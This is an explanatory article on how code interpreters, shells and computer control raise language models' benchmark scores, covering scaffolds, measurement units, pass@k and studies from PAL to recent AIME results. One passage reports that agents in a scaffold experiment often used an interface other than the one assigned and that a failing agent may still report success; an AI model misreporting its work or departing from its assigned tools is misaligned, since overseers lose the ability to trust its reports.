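# How much code execution and computer control raise the measured abilities of language models

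## What is being added, and how is the gain measured?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. On its own it cannot open a file, run a calculation or press a button. Developers add those abilities with software that reads what the model writes, carries out some of it on a computer, and feeds the result back as input. Chat assistants that draw charts from a spreadsheet, programming assistants that repair software, and agents that fill in web forms all work this way. An evaluator can test the same model with and without such a tool, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The tool gain is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it. The main difficulty is finding two scores where only the tool differs.

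### One task in four set-ups

Suppose a bookshop keeps its orders in a file of 3,000 rows, and the owner wants to know the total takings for March.

A text-only system receives and returns text, and nothing executes the code it writes. To get a total for March, the owner has to paste the rows into the prompt. The model can give a total immediately or work through the additions in words first. Either way, it generates the total by the same process as the rest of its text. The model may also write a correct program for adding the rows, but the owner has to run it.

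Code execution supplies the missing step. The model writes a few lines of Python that select March and sum a column, an interpreter runs them, and the model receives the result as text. According to *Code execution tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, a command returns its printed output, any error messages, and a code that is zero for success and nonzero for failure. The same page says that Claude runs code for long or precision-sensitive calculations and for data files, but answers simple arithmetic and well-known facts directly. A model may therefore not use a tool that an evaluator has switched on.

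A shell is a command line through which the model can read files, edit them and start programs, so the owner no longer has to paste anything. The model lists the folder, finds the orders file, prints its first rows and writes a script. If the script stops with an error because a new employee typed the dates in a different format, the model receives the error message, rewrites the script, runs it again and saves the total in a report. Products don't always separate an interpreter from a shell. Anthropic's code execution tool, for example, offers Python, shell commands and file editing together.

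Computer control means operating ordinary software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. For example, a model receives a screenshot of the desktop and returns a click at the pixel position of the spreadsheet icon. It then receives a new screenshot, types a formula into an empty cell, and reads the total from the next screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17 such actions, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and zooming in on small print. This lets the model use programs that have no command line, but it has to locate the right cell in an image. The documentation's quick-start example also gives the model a shell and a text editor, so readers have to check whether a "computer use" score includes code execution.

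### What the scaffold does at each turn

In three of these set-ups, the scaffold runs the code and does the clicking. The scaffold is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the loop of action and result. The model and scaffold together make up an agent. Many authors say "harness" instead of "scaffold", and *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, uses both words for every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) gives much the same list of parts: prompts, tools, memory mechanisms and control logic.

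At the start of each turn, the scaffold assembles the model's input from the standing instructions, the task, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of the run so far. The model has no memory of earlier requests, so the scaffold must resend the tool descriptions every turn. In a job of twenty exchanges it sends them twenty times, as Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*. The model returns text that contains either an answer or a request for an action, such as a shell command. The scaffold parses the text and carries out any request, normally inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the machine from mistakes. It adds the output, error message or screenshot to the record, and the next turn begins. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no further request or the run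 reaches a limit. Anthropic's sample program for computer control stops after ten rounds unless the developer changes the number.

In the bookshop example, the first turn produces a list of files, the second a few sample rows, the third the date error and the fourth a total. The rewritten script accounts for the error only because the scaffold included the error message in the input for the fourth turn. With the same model and shell, a scaffold that cut too much from long error messages could have caused the task to fail at that point.

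Scaffolds differ widely in such details. Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold*. The agents gave the model between 0 and 37 tools and, among them, used seven different strategies for shortening a record that had grown too long for the model's input. Seven of the agents used the plain loop described above as their main structure. One, Agentless, runs a fixed series of steps with no feedback between them, while Moatless Tools searches a tree of possible actions, scores the branches and returns to the promising ones. "The model with a shell" therefore describes an experimental condition only loosely, and a score obtained under it applies to the model with one particular scaffold.

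### Which comparison measures a tool gain?

Only a comparison of the same model with and without the tool isolates the gain from the tool. *When Tools Get in the Way*, a 2026 paper on tools that a question does not need, gives a model an identical question with a tool unavailable and then with it available. The paper looks for harm, but the same design can measure benefit equally well. For the bookshop, it would mean using the same model, rows, wording and marking, with the interpreter present or absent. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that comparisons between tool use and reasoning without tools are more sensitive to prompt phrasing, and recommends reporting results under several phrasings.

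An ablation is an experiment that removes one component and holds the rest fixed. Removing a scaffold's components one at a time can mislead, because the value of one may depend on another. For example, a memory for earlier results is of little use to an agent that has no tool to produce any. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) therefore tests every combination of five components: planning instructions, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-evaluation. This requires 2⁵ = 32 configurations, and a sixth component would double that to 64, which is why few experimenters test every combination.

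Even a careful on/off test measures the effect of offering a tool, which can differ from the effect of using it. Alier Forment and colleagues ran the same software task through seven scaffolds to compare two ways of reaching an online service, a shell and a catalogue of named operations. The team logged every call and found that the agents often used an interface other than the one they were assigned. It judged success by inspecting the finished work, because an agent that fails may still report success.

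Comparing two different systems mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the tools or scaffold. Rombaut mentions a study that compared one coding agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another running on DeepSeek-V3. When their behaviour differed, nobody could tell whether the model or the scaffold was responsible. In a hypothetical example, model A scores 50% without an interpreter and 70% with one, while model B scores 60% and 65%. Comparing A with the interpreter to B without it shows a 10-point advantage for A, although the interpreter adds 20 points to A's score and 5 to B's.

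SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to resolve real problem reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, has a "Bash Only" leaderboard that runs every model in the same scaffold, a minimal shell loop. This allows a fair ranking of models under that loop, but it can't show how much the shell itself contributes, because every model has one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing at least two models in each of at least two scaffolds, with the same task order, execution environment and stopping rules. If one scaffold includes the tool and the other doesn't, the gain from the tool can be calculated for each model and compared across models.

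A rise in scores on one benchmark over several years is even weaker evidence. Models, scaffolds and the amount of computation per task all changed over that time, and some of the test questions may have entered the training data. Developers were also adding shells during the same period, but the shells' contribution cannot be determined from the rise in scores. Zhang and colleagues observe that readers treat a single benchmark number as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress, and the performance of an agent they might deploy. They accept only the last interpretation without further analysis, which seems right because the number measures the performance of one combination of model and scaffold.

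### Why the unit matters

In two invented results, a tool raises one score from 40% to 60% and another from 94% to 99%. We write p for the score without the tool and q for the score with it, both as fractions.

| Unit | From 40% to 60% | From 94% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points: q − p | 20 | 5 |
| Ratio of scores: q / p | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Share of errors removed: (q − p) / (1 − p) | one third | five sixths |
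| Factor by which the odds rise: [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)] | 2.25 | about 6.3 |

The odds are the number of successes per failure, so a score of 60% means odds of 1.5 and a score of 99% means odds of 99. The tool did more in the first case by the first two measures, and more in the second case by the other two. The measures suit different purposes, so arithmetic can't settle which is correct. A gain in percentage points, the difference between two percentages, is the number of additional tasks solved out of every hundred. Someone who has to find and repair the failures will care more that they fell from six in a hundred to one. Ratios of scores make gains from a low start look large. For example, going from 1% to 3% triples the score but adds only two tasks in a hundred.

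Odds make it easier to compare gains from different starting points, but near the top of the scale they depend on very few tasks. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, one more failure would lower the score from 99% to 98% and the gain in odds from a factor of 6.3 to 3.1. A gain in any unit is hard to interpret without the starting score and the number of tasks.

The second example also shows a ceiling effect, in which differences shrink as scores approach the maximum. A model that scores 94% can gain at most 6 points, however useful the tool. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the high scorers. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers of the most capable models to watch for saturation. The network is a group of government bodies that includes the United States, the United Kingdom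 and the European Union. When a tool gain shrinks from one generation of models to the next, the newer models may need the tool less, or their scores may be too close to the maximum to show its full benefit.

### Attempts, budgets and effort

A score also depends on how many tries the model gets. Pass@1 is the share of tasks it solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. The difference can be larger than the gains from many tools. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave 164 short programming problems to Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public code. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Codex was a text-only system by the definition above in both cases, because the researchers ran its programs only to grade them and never returned the output to the model.

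To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues generate n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass the tests. They then compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k contains no correct attempt. With ten attempts of which three are correct, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The higher figure assumes that somebody can recognise the right attempt. A further-trained version of Codex produced a correct program within a hundred attempts on 77.5% of the problems; when the researchers kept only the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the share was 44.5%.

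Agents working in a loop usually also face a token budget, a cap on how much text a model may read and write during one task (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Loops use it up quickly because the scaffold keeps resending the record, so a cap that a text-only system never reaches can stop an agent halfway through its task. In the experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues, the task had six steps, from finding a problem report to counting the files in a folder, and the median completed run used 81,510 input tokens.

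Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance before judging it, for instance by rewriting prompts or adjusting settings. The International Network's guide warns that too little effort hides abilities the model has, while tuning on the questions used for the final score inflates that score. It advises testers to keep separate questions for tuning and scoring. Measuring the gain from tools involves comparing two systems, so unequal effort can also distort the result. If engineers spend weeks refining the agent but give the text-only system the first prompt that came to mind, part of the difference they report comes from that refinement rather than from the tools.

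## Why does running code make a model more accurate?

Suppose a model works through a 100-step calculation in text and gets each step right 99% of the time. If mistakes are independent and any mistake spoils the answer, the model's chance of getting the right answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the model instead writes a program for the calculation, and the program is right 90% of the time, running it gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the calculation has 100 steps or 100,000. The model can make a mistake only when writing the program, because the interpreter runs the steps without adding errors.

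With these numbers, text is slightly more accurate for calculations of up to ten steps, and the program is more accurate for longer ones. If the bookshop took 250 orders in March, a model adding them up in text would reach the right total about 8% of the time.

### How small errors add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) turn this reasoning into a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. The longest task that a model completes with probability s therefore has about

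H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a success rate of one half, H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the manageable task ten times longer. A better model can thus do without the interpreter on longer calculations, although the interpreter keeps its advantage on calculations that are longer still.

The formula assumes that accuracy per step is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested real models by giving each one a list of five-letter words with numbers attached, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure came from carrying out simple steps. When Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, answered without written working, it was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns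 it had the correct total less than half the time.

Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns and inserted wrong totals. The models made more mistakes when the record contained more wrong totals, so assuming independent errors is too optimistic for these models. Models trained to write out long reasoning before answering did not show this effect. They could also add up many more numbers in a single turn. With a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Recent models can therefore do far better on easy steps than the 99% used as an illustration in the opening example.

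*LEAD* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, likewise attributes many failures on long puzzles to errors in carrying out the plan, because the failures occur even when the plan is trivial or supplied. If that is right, an interpreter should help most when a model has the right method but must apply it many times.

### Code written, code simulated, code run

When a model runs code instead of reasoning in prose, it writes in a different language and an interpreter works out the result. Code might help merely because writing it forces the model to be explicit. To separate the effects of these two changes, *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes an intermediate condition in which the model writes a program and then predicts its output in text.

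| Condition | What the model writes | What produces the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Reasoning in words, with code forbidden | The model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | A Python program, then a walk through its steps | The model | 17.37% |
| Executed code | The same Python program | A Python interpreter | 48.84% |

The model produces the answer itself in both prose and simulated code, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of writing code. Simulated and executed code use the same program, so the difference between those two measures the effect of running it.

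The experiment covered 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, string matching and finding routes through networks. Six models attempted every problem three times in each condition. Writing code instead of prose raised accuracy by 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61), so the true effect may well be zero. Running the code added another 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71), for a total advantage of 31.6 points over prose. The gain from running the code ranged across the six models from about 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 37 for Codestral, a model specialised in programming. *PAL* (2022), an early paper on program-aided prompting, had found that most of the benefit disappeared when a model had to work out the code's output itself.

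A short piece of decision theory shows where the 31.47 points come from. Let C be the event that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it. Let e be the chance that the model's simulation goes wrong although the program is right, and r the chance that the simulation arrives at the right answer although the program fails. Then

error rate of simulation − error rate of execution = P(C) · e − P(not C) · r.

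The first term is the share of cases in which the program was right but the model simulated it incorrectly, which Tong and colleagues measured at 33.08%. The second is the share in which the program was wrong but the model still gave the right answer, which was 1.61%. Subtracting the second from the first gives the 31.47 points. The program was right in 48.84% of cases, and dividing 33.08 by 48.84 gives an e of about 68%, so the models went wrong on about two out of three correct programs when they had to predict the output themselves. The 1.61% overstates how often a model repaired a flawed program, because the model could have ignored the program and answered directly from the question.

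An interpreter runs a program as written, even if the program is wrong. Wrong answers made up 70% of the failures of executed code, and the rest were syntax errors, crashes and timeouts. The wrong answers correspond to the 10% of failures in the opening example, which reliable execution can't remove.

Tong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that reasoning in code is no worse than reasoning in prose. They represent reasoning as a core that determines the answer plus irrelevant variation in wording, and assume that prose has all of code's irrelevant variation and more. In a linear model with squared error, the extra variation can only increase the expected error. Most of this conclusion is already in the assumption, which fails if prose sometimes contains useful information that the program leaves out. To test the argument, they translated programs back into prose and gave a model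 each translation with its question. In the main run, accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy with the model's original prose. In a check with Claude Haiku 4.5, however, accuracy was 5.7 to 13.3 points lower with the translations, depending on how many examples the translating model received. The direct comparison of the three conditions is much better evidence than this argument.

Several features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. Every task had a single checkable answer and a known algorithm, which favours an interpreter most. Python also came with five scientific libraries, including PuLP, which solves optimisation problems. On the six hardest kinds of problem, which included optimisation and route planning, execution raised accuracy from 16.8% to 69.7%. A program can call a ready-made solver in one line, while a model simulating that line has to find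 the solution itself, so part of this gain may come from the library rather than from error-free repetition. Ten of the 40 tasks had a score of zero in all three conditions. Some of them involved sorting, which these models can certainly program, so the answer format may be the cause.

The gap looks smaller for stronger models. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in prose and 54.0% with executed code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7% in prose (330 usable answers), 73.4% with simulated code (158) and 77.5% with executed code (138). Because these percentages cover different sets of problems, the four-point difference between simulation and execution can't be taken as the gain from running the code.

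Running code also requires a task that a program can express. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that range from arithmetic to recommending films. An older OpenAI model scored 72% by reasoning in prose and only 48% when Python had to run everything it wrote. Nobody can write a dependable function that detects sarcasm, for example, and a program that calls one stops. When the model simulated the whole program itself, it scored between 57% and 63%. It scored highest, 84%, when Python ran every line it could and the model supplied the values of the lines that failed. To count the fruit in a list of objects, for instance, the model decides that a plum is a fruit and Python does the counting.

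### What happens as the calculation grows

If execution matters because errors accumulate, its advantage should widen as the calculation gets longer. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a task for *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* in which they could vary the length and leave everything else alone. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.)

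The model has to find a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term has a switch and three of twelve input bits, and it equals 1 when the switch is on and all three bits are 1. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The model receives the first g terms and 32 rows of inputs with their outputs, and has to name the three bits of the next term. In every row, that term's switch is on and all later switches are off.

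To solve the task, the model counts how many of the known terms fire in each row and removes their effect from the output. If three known terms fire, they would produce a 1 by themselves, so an output of 0 means that the hidden term fired too. The model then looks for the three bits that are 1 in every row where the hidden term fired. Random guessing succeeds once in 220 attempts. The depth g is the number of known terms to account for. At a depth of 127, the model must check 32 × 127 = 4,064 combinations of row and term, and one miscount reverses the conclusion for a row. A program can do these checks with the same few lines of code at any depth.

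Koplow and colleagues ran OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, with and without the developer's own code execution tool.

| Depth g | Sol 5.6, no execution | Sol 5.6, execution | Opus 4.8, no execution | Opus 4.8, execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

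Four more runs of Sol at the greatest depth ended in server errors. Counting them as failures would lower its score there only from 96% to 88%. The samples at depth 15 are small, and the table doesn't show where the decline begins because no depths between 15 and 127 were tested. But for the same model and the same kind of question, the tool gain rises from zero to nearly 100 points as the calculation grows. An average tool gain therefore depends heavily on how many long calculations the benchmark contains.

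The experiment measures how much bookkeeping a model can do reliably within a single step. The researchers supplied all earlier terms correctly, so a mistake at one depth never carried over to the next, as it could in a chain of discoveries where each builds on the last.

Smaller models failed at lower depths. The larger of two Qwen3 reasoning models (30 billion parameters) scored close to chance at a depth of 31 without code execution, but was nearly perfect at greater depths with it. Qwen3 models that answer without long reasoning also improved with execution, but their accuracy still declined with depth.

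Koplow and colleagues tested whether such gains arise because a tool gives the model a chance to look at its work again, or because a good program in the record points it in the right direction. After a Qwen3 model had solved a step with the tool at a depth of 31, the researchers left the working program and its output in the record, told the model that no more code would run, and presented the next step. The model could make a prediction and revise it three times. The 30-billion-parameter model was right in 0.4% of attempts, and the 4-billion-parameter model in 0.2% at first and 0% after revision. Guessing would give about 0.45%, so having the program there to follow by hand, as in the simulated condition of Tong and colleagues, did not help. The researchers ran this test only on the two small models, so it does not show how well a leading model would do with a working program in view.

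At a depth of 127, the 30-billion-parameter model often needed only one call to the interpreter, while the 4-billion-parameter model often wrote a faulty program at first and needed several rounds of running it, reading the result and correcting the code. In these rounds, running the code also helps the model find its own mistakes, a benefit the opening example leaves out. A scaffold that allowed only one call would have understated what the smaller model can do. The extra calls did not require a much larger token budget. At a depth of 31, average token use rose by at most about 35%, and the larger model frequently used fewer tokens with the tool than without it.

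### Does a tool enlarge what a model can produce?

All this evidence concerns reliability. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) make the stronger claim that a tool strictly enlarges the set of solutions a model can produce. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Lin and Xu start from the result that this training can change how often a text-only model produces a solution but can't introduce one to which the original model gave zero probability. They set out to prove that a tool removes this limit.

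A model's empirical support for a question is the set of outputs it produces with a probability of at least some threshold ε, which excludes outputs too rare to turn up in practice. According to the theorem, for some threshold and some family of problems, giving a text-only model a tool adds outputs to its empirical support and removes none.

The proof has two halves. A model with a tool can always refrain from calling it, so it can still write whatever it could write before. To show that it can also do more, Lin and Xu use a random oracle, an imaginary device that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and repeats the same string whenever the input recurs. Suppose the solution to a problem contains the oracle's reply. A model with access to the oracle asks for it. A text-only model has to guess, so

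probability without the tool = probability with the tool × 2⁻ᵐ.

With m = 256, the factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷. Any threshold between the two probabilities includes the solution for one model and excludes it for the other.

The theorem needs a probability threshold because a language model ordinarily gives every finite text some positive probability, as *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a paper on the limits of reinforcement learning, points out. The text-only model's support therefore already includes the right string of 256 bits. Only its empirical support, the set of texts with probability above the threshold, can grow. The theorem concerns solutions that are hopelessly unlikely without a tool, but not impossible.

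The first half of the proof also has a gap. Because the model can still answer without the tool, the probability of an old solution stays above zero, but the theorem requires it to stay above ε. A model that runs code whenever it can may almost never write a prose solution that it used to find regularly.

The proof's choice of a random oracle matters most for real tasks, because nobody can work out the oracle's reply by reasoning. The proof therefore fits tools that supply outside information, such as a database or a measuring instrument. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a model can in principle reach it in text. A model can also in principle work through the hash functions that random oracles idealise, since they are published procedures with a fixed series of steps.

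Lin and Xu's second theorem, about token limits, is more relevant to practice. They group outputs that carry out the same algorithm into one strategy, and call a strategy feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can produce at least one version of it that fits. A program that checks ten million numbers in a loop takes a few dozen tokens. Describing each check in words takes tens of millions, more than any budget the model is likely to have. For every budget, there is a problem large enough that only the program fits.

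In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, the shortest solution for 15 disks has 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves. Writing them out at five tokens a move would take more than 160,000 tokens. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several models instead wrote a short program that prints the moves, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. The models could write this program without an interpreter, but would need one to run it and produce the list of moves.

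This second theorem also has limits. It compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, but a model working in text may find a different algorithm. A loop takes ten million steps to add the whole numbers from 1 to ten million, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum in one line. The budget also counts tokens but not running time, and an exhaustive search that fits in a few lines of code can run longer than any sandbox allows.

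### How much of the theory appears in test results

Lin and Xu tested their claim with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 512 of the hardest problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem. If a tool only made the model more consistent, the text-only model should catch up given enough attempts.

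| Benchmark | pass@1, text only | pass@1, Python | pass@256, text only | pass@256, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH selection | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On the two examinations, which have 30 problems each, the lead of the model with Python narrows to two and three problems at 256 attempts. A ceiling effect is likely here, and because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, even 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The Omni-MATH selection is more informative, and there the lead shrinks only from 15.4 to 13.7 points. Of its 512 problems, only the model with Python solved 15.4%, and only the text-only model solved 1.8%. The gap in the first proof would lead us to expect some problems that only the text-only model solves, although chance could also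 produce some of them.

Python also helped on problems that didn't involve heavy arithmetic. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far each problem lends itself to computation. On the problems with the lowest ratings, Python still added about 9 points at 256 attempts. Some of the recorded solutions suggest how. In one problem, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon exists. It first reduced the geometry to an equation with one unknown, then wrote a loop that tested all 10,000 pairs. In other cases, it tested a conjecture on a few numerical examples before attempting a proof.

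A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256. Both models were also limited to 16,384 tokens per answer. Some of the text-only failures may be due to this limit, as the second theorem would predict, and the model might solve those problems with a higher one.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the model with Python had gone through reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, while Lin and Xu label the text-only model in these curves simply as Qwen3-8B. Training may therefore account for part of the difference. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of such training in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a search tool instead of Python. They tested a model with the tool before and after reinforcement learning,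 allowing 64 attempts per question. On 100 questions that required two linked searches, the trained model solved five that the original never solved and failed one that the original had solved. On 100 mathematics problems without any tool, it gained three and lost three, which indicates how much such counts vary by chance. The gain from training was small, but it came from 200 training questions and a different kind of task, so it can't be subtracted from the 15.4%. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version of Qwen3-8B with the same method and problems. Running the same 256-attempt test on that version would show how much of the gain comes from Python.

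## How much does a Python interpreter add in mathematics, and is the gap closing?

In November 2022, two research groups published nearly the same idea, which was to have a language model answer word problems by writing Python and let an interpreter compute the result. Both groups ran the same model with and without the interpreter, so their results show how large the gain was at the start.

### Word problems turned into programs

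The prompt in *PAL*, short for program-aided language models, contains a few solved problems whose solutions are short programs, followed by a new problem. Suppose the bookshop opens with 40 copies of a novel, sells three an hour for six hours and receives a box of 12. How many copies does it have at closing time? A model reasoning in prose would write that the shop sold 18 copies and that 40 − 18 + 12 = 34. A model using program-aided prompting would write something like this:

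```
copies_at_opening = 40
copies_sold = 3 * 6
copies_delivered = 12
answer = copies_at_opening - copies_sold + copies_delivered
```

The number 34 does not appear in the program. The examples in the prompt omit the final results, so the model leaves the arithmetic to Python. Python runs the program once, at the end, and the program's output counts as the answer. The model never receives that output, so it can't correct a faulty program as the agents described earlier can.

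On GSM8K, the best known of eight sets of school-level word problems, Codex scored 65.6% in prose and 72.0% with programs, a gain of 6.4 percentage points. On six others, the gain was between 2.7 and 7.0 points. About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so much of its arithmetic is easy. The researchers therefore built a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. On GSM-Hard, Codex scored 23.1% in prose and 61.2% with programs, a gain of 38.1 points, although the problems required the same reasoning. The researchers also compared Codex's prose solutions to the original and harder versions of 25 questions. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, which points to arithmetic as the main cause of failure.

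Running a program also helps only if the program is correct. When the researchers replaced descriptive variable names with single letters, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for prose in the same comparison. Python runs both versions the same way, so the model must have written wrong programs more often. An older general-purpose OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, also did better with prose than with programs, but its two successors did better with programs.

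The abstract of *PAL* reports a 15-point lead on GSM8K rather than 6.4 because it compares Codex writing programs with PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model reasoning in prose. PaLM scored 56.9%, which was 15.1 points lower. Codex was already 8.7 points ahead when both models reasoned in prose, so more than half of the lead comes from the difference between the models, and the interpreter accounts for only the other 6.4 points. The comparison does show that a smaller system with a tool can beat a larger one without it.

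Even the 6.4-point gain depends on how many answers the model may give. When the researchers sampled 40 answers per question and took the most common one, the gain was only 2.4 points, from 78.0% with prose to 80.4% with programs. Arithmetic slips probably lead to many different wrong answers, so a vote can remove some of the errors an interpreter would have prevented.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, used the same approach on five sets of word problems and three sets of questions about company finances. Their programs could also call SymPy, a Python library that solves equations. Across seven of the eight sets, Codex averaged 56.7% when it reasoned in prose and 68.9% when it wrote programs. The largest gain was on FinQA, one of the financial sets, from 40.4% to 64.5%. The researchers attribute this gain mainly to the mistakes Codex made in prose when calculating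 with large numbers, often in the millions.

Chen, Ma and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, where the model reasons in prose and a calculator corrects the equations it writes. This raised the GSM8K score from 63.1% to only 65.4%, while full programs reached 71.6%. They attribute the small gain to the rigid way the calculator is applied to the finished text, which misses many of the calculations.

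Their tests of GPT-4 give an early indication of how the gain from a Python interpreter changes as models improve. The gain on GSM8K fell from 8.5 points for Codex to 5.2 for GPT-4, and on FinQA from 24.1 to 15.8. On SVAMP, another set of school problems, it fell from 8.8 points to 0.4, but GPT-4 already scored 97.0% there when reasoning in prose, which left little room for improvement. The better model did not always gain less, since on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the gain rose from 8.8 points to 12.0. The interpreter also removed a larger share of GPT-4's errors on GSM8K (65%) than of Codex's (23%).

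### Paired scores since 2022

School problems soon became too easy to separate the best models, so researchers moved to competition mathematics. In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. GPT-4 solved 42.2% of them, and GPT-4 Code Interpreter, which writes and runs Python as it works, solved 69.7%.

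The 27.5-point difference does not isolate the effect of the interpreter, because Zhou and colleagues describe the second system as an improved version of GPT-4. They also varied the use of code within that system. Accuracy was 6.9 points higher when the prompt allowed a single block of code than when it forbade code. Accuracy rose again when the model could run code any number of times, which let it work in short steps and correct programs that failed or gave implausible results. Asking the model to check its answers with code and taking a weighted vote over several solutions brought the score to 84.3%. That is 14.6 points above the same model's usual score with the same interpreter, so how a model uses Python can matter as much as having access to it.

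From 2024 on, developers mostly reported results on AIME, the American exam that Lin and Xu also used. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and scores between these steps are averages over repeated runs. *ReTool* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba mathematics model, at 30.0% on AIME 2024 in its ordinary mode and 40.0% in its tool mode.

OpenAI published the scores with Python for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini when it released the models in April (OpenAI, 2025), and the scores without tools in August, in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains both sets of scores for two models whose weights anyone can download. The newest pair of scores in the table comes from *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026). Cheng, Zhang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models to use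 Python while reasoning and named the results TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B.

| Year | Model | Test | Tool off | Tool on | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Codex | GSM8K | 65.6% | 72.0% | 6.4 | 19% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | GSM8K | 92.0% | 97.2% | 5.2 | 65% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 and its Code Interpreter version | MATH | 42.2% | 69.7% | 27.5 | 48% |
| 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 40.0% | 10.0 | 14% |
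| 2025 | o3 | AIME 2025 | 88.9% | 98.4% | 9.5 | 86% |
| 2025 | o4-mini | AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 | 93% |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, high effort | AIME 2025 | 92.5% | 97.9% | 5.4 | 72% |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | 100.0% | not reported | at most 0 | none left |
| 2026 | TRICE-30B | AIME 2025 | 89.2% | 99.2% | 10.0 | 93% |

The gain in points depends mostly on how difficult the test was for the model, and it does not fall steadily from year to year. On AIME 2025 the gains range from 5 to 10 points, but none of these models could have gained more than about 11. The tool eliminated between 72% and 93% of the errors they made without it. GPT-5 scored 94.6% without tools in August 2025, which left only 5.4 points to gain. Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported a perfect score without tools.

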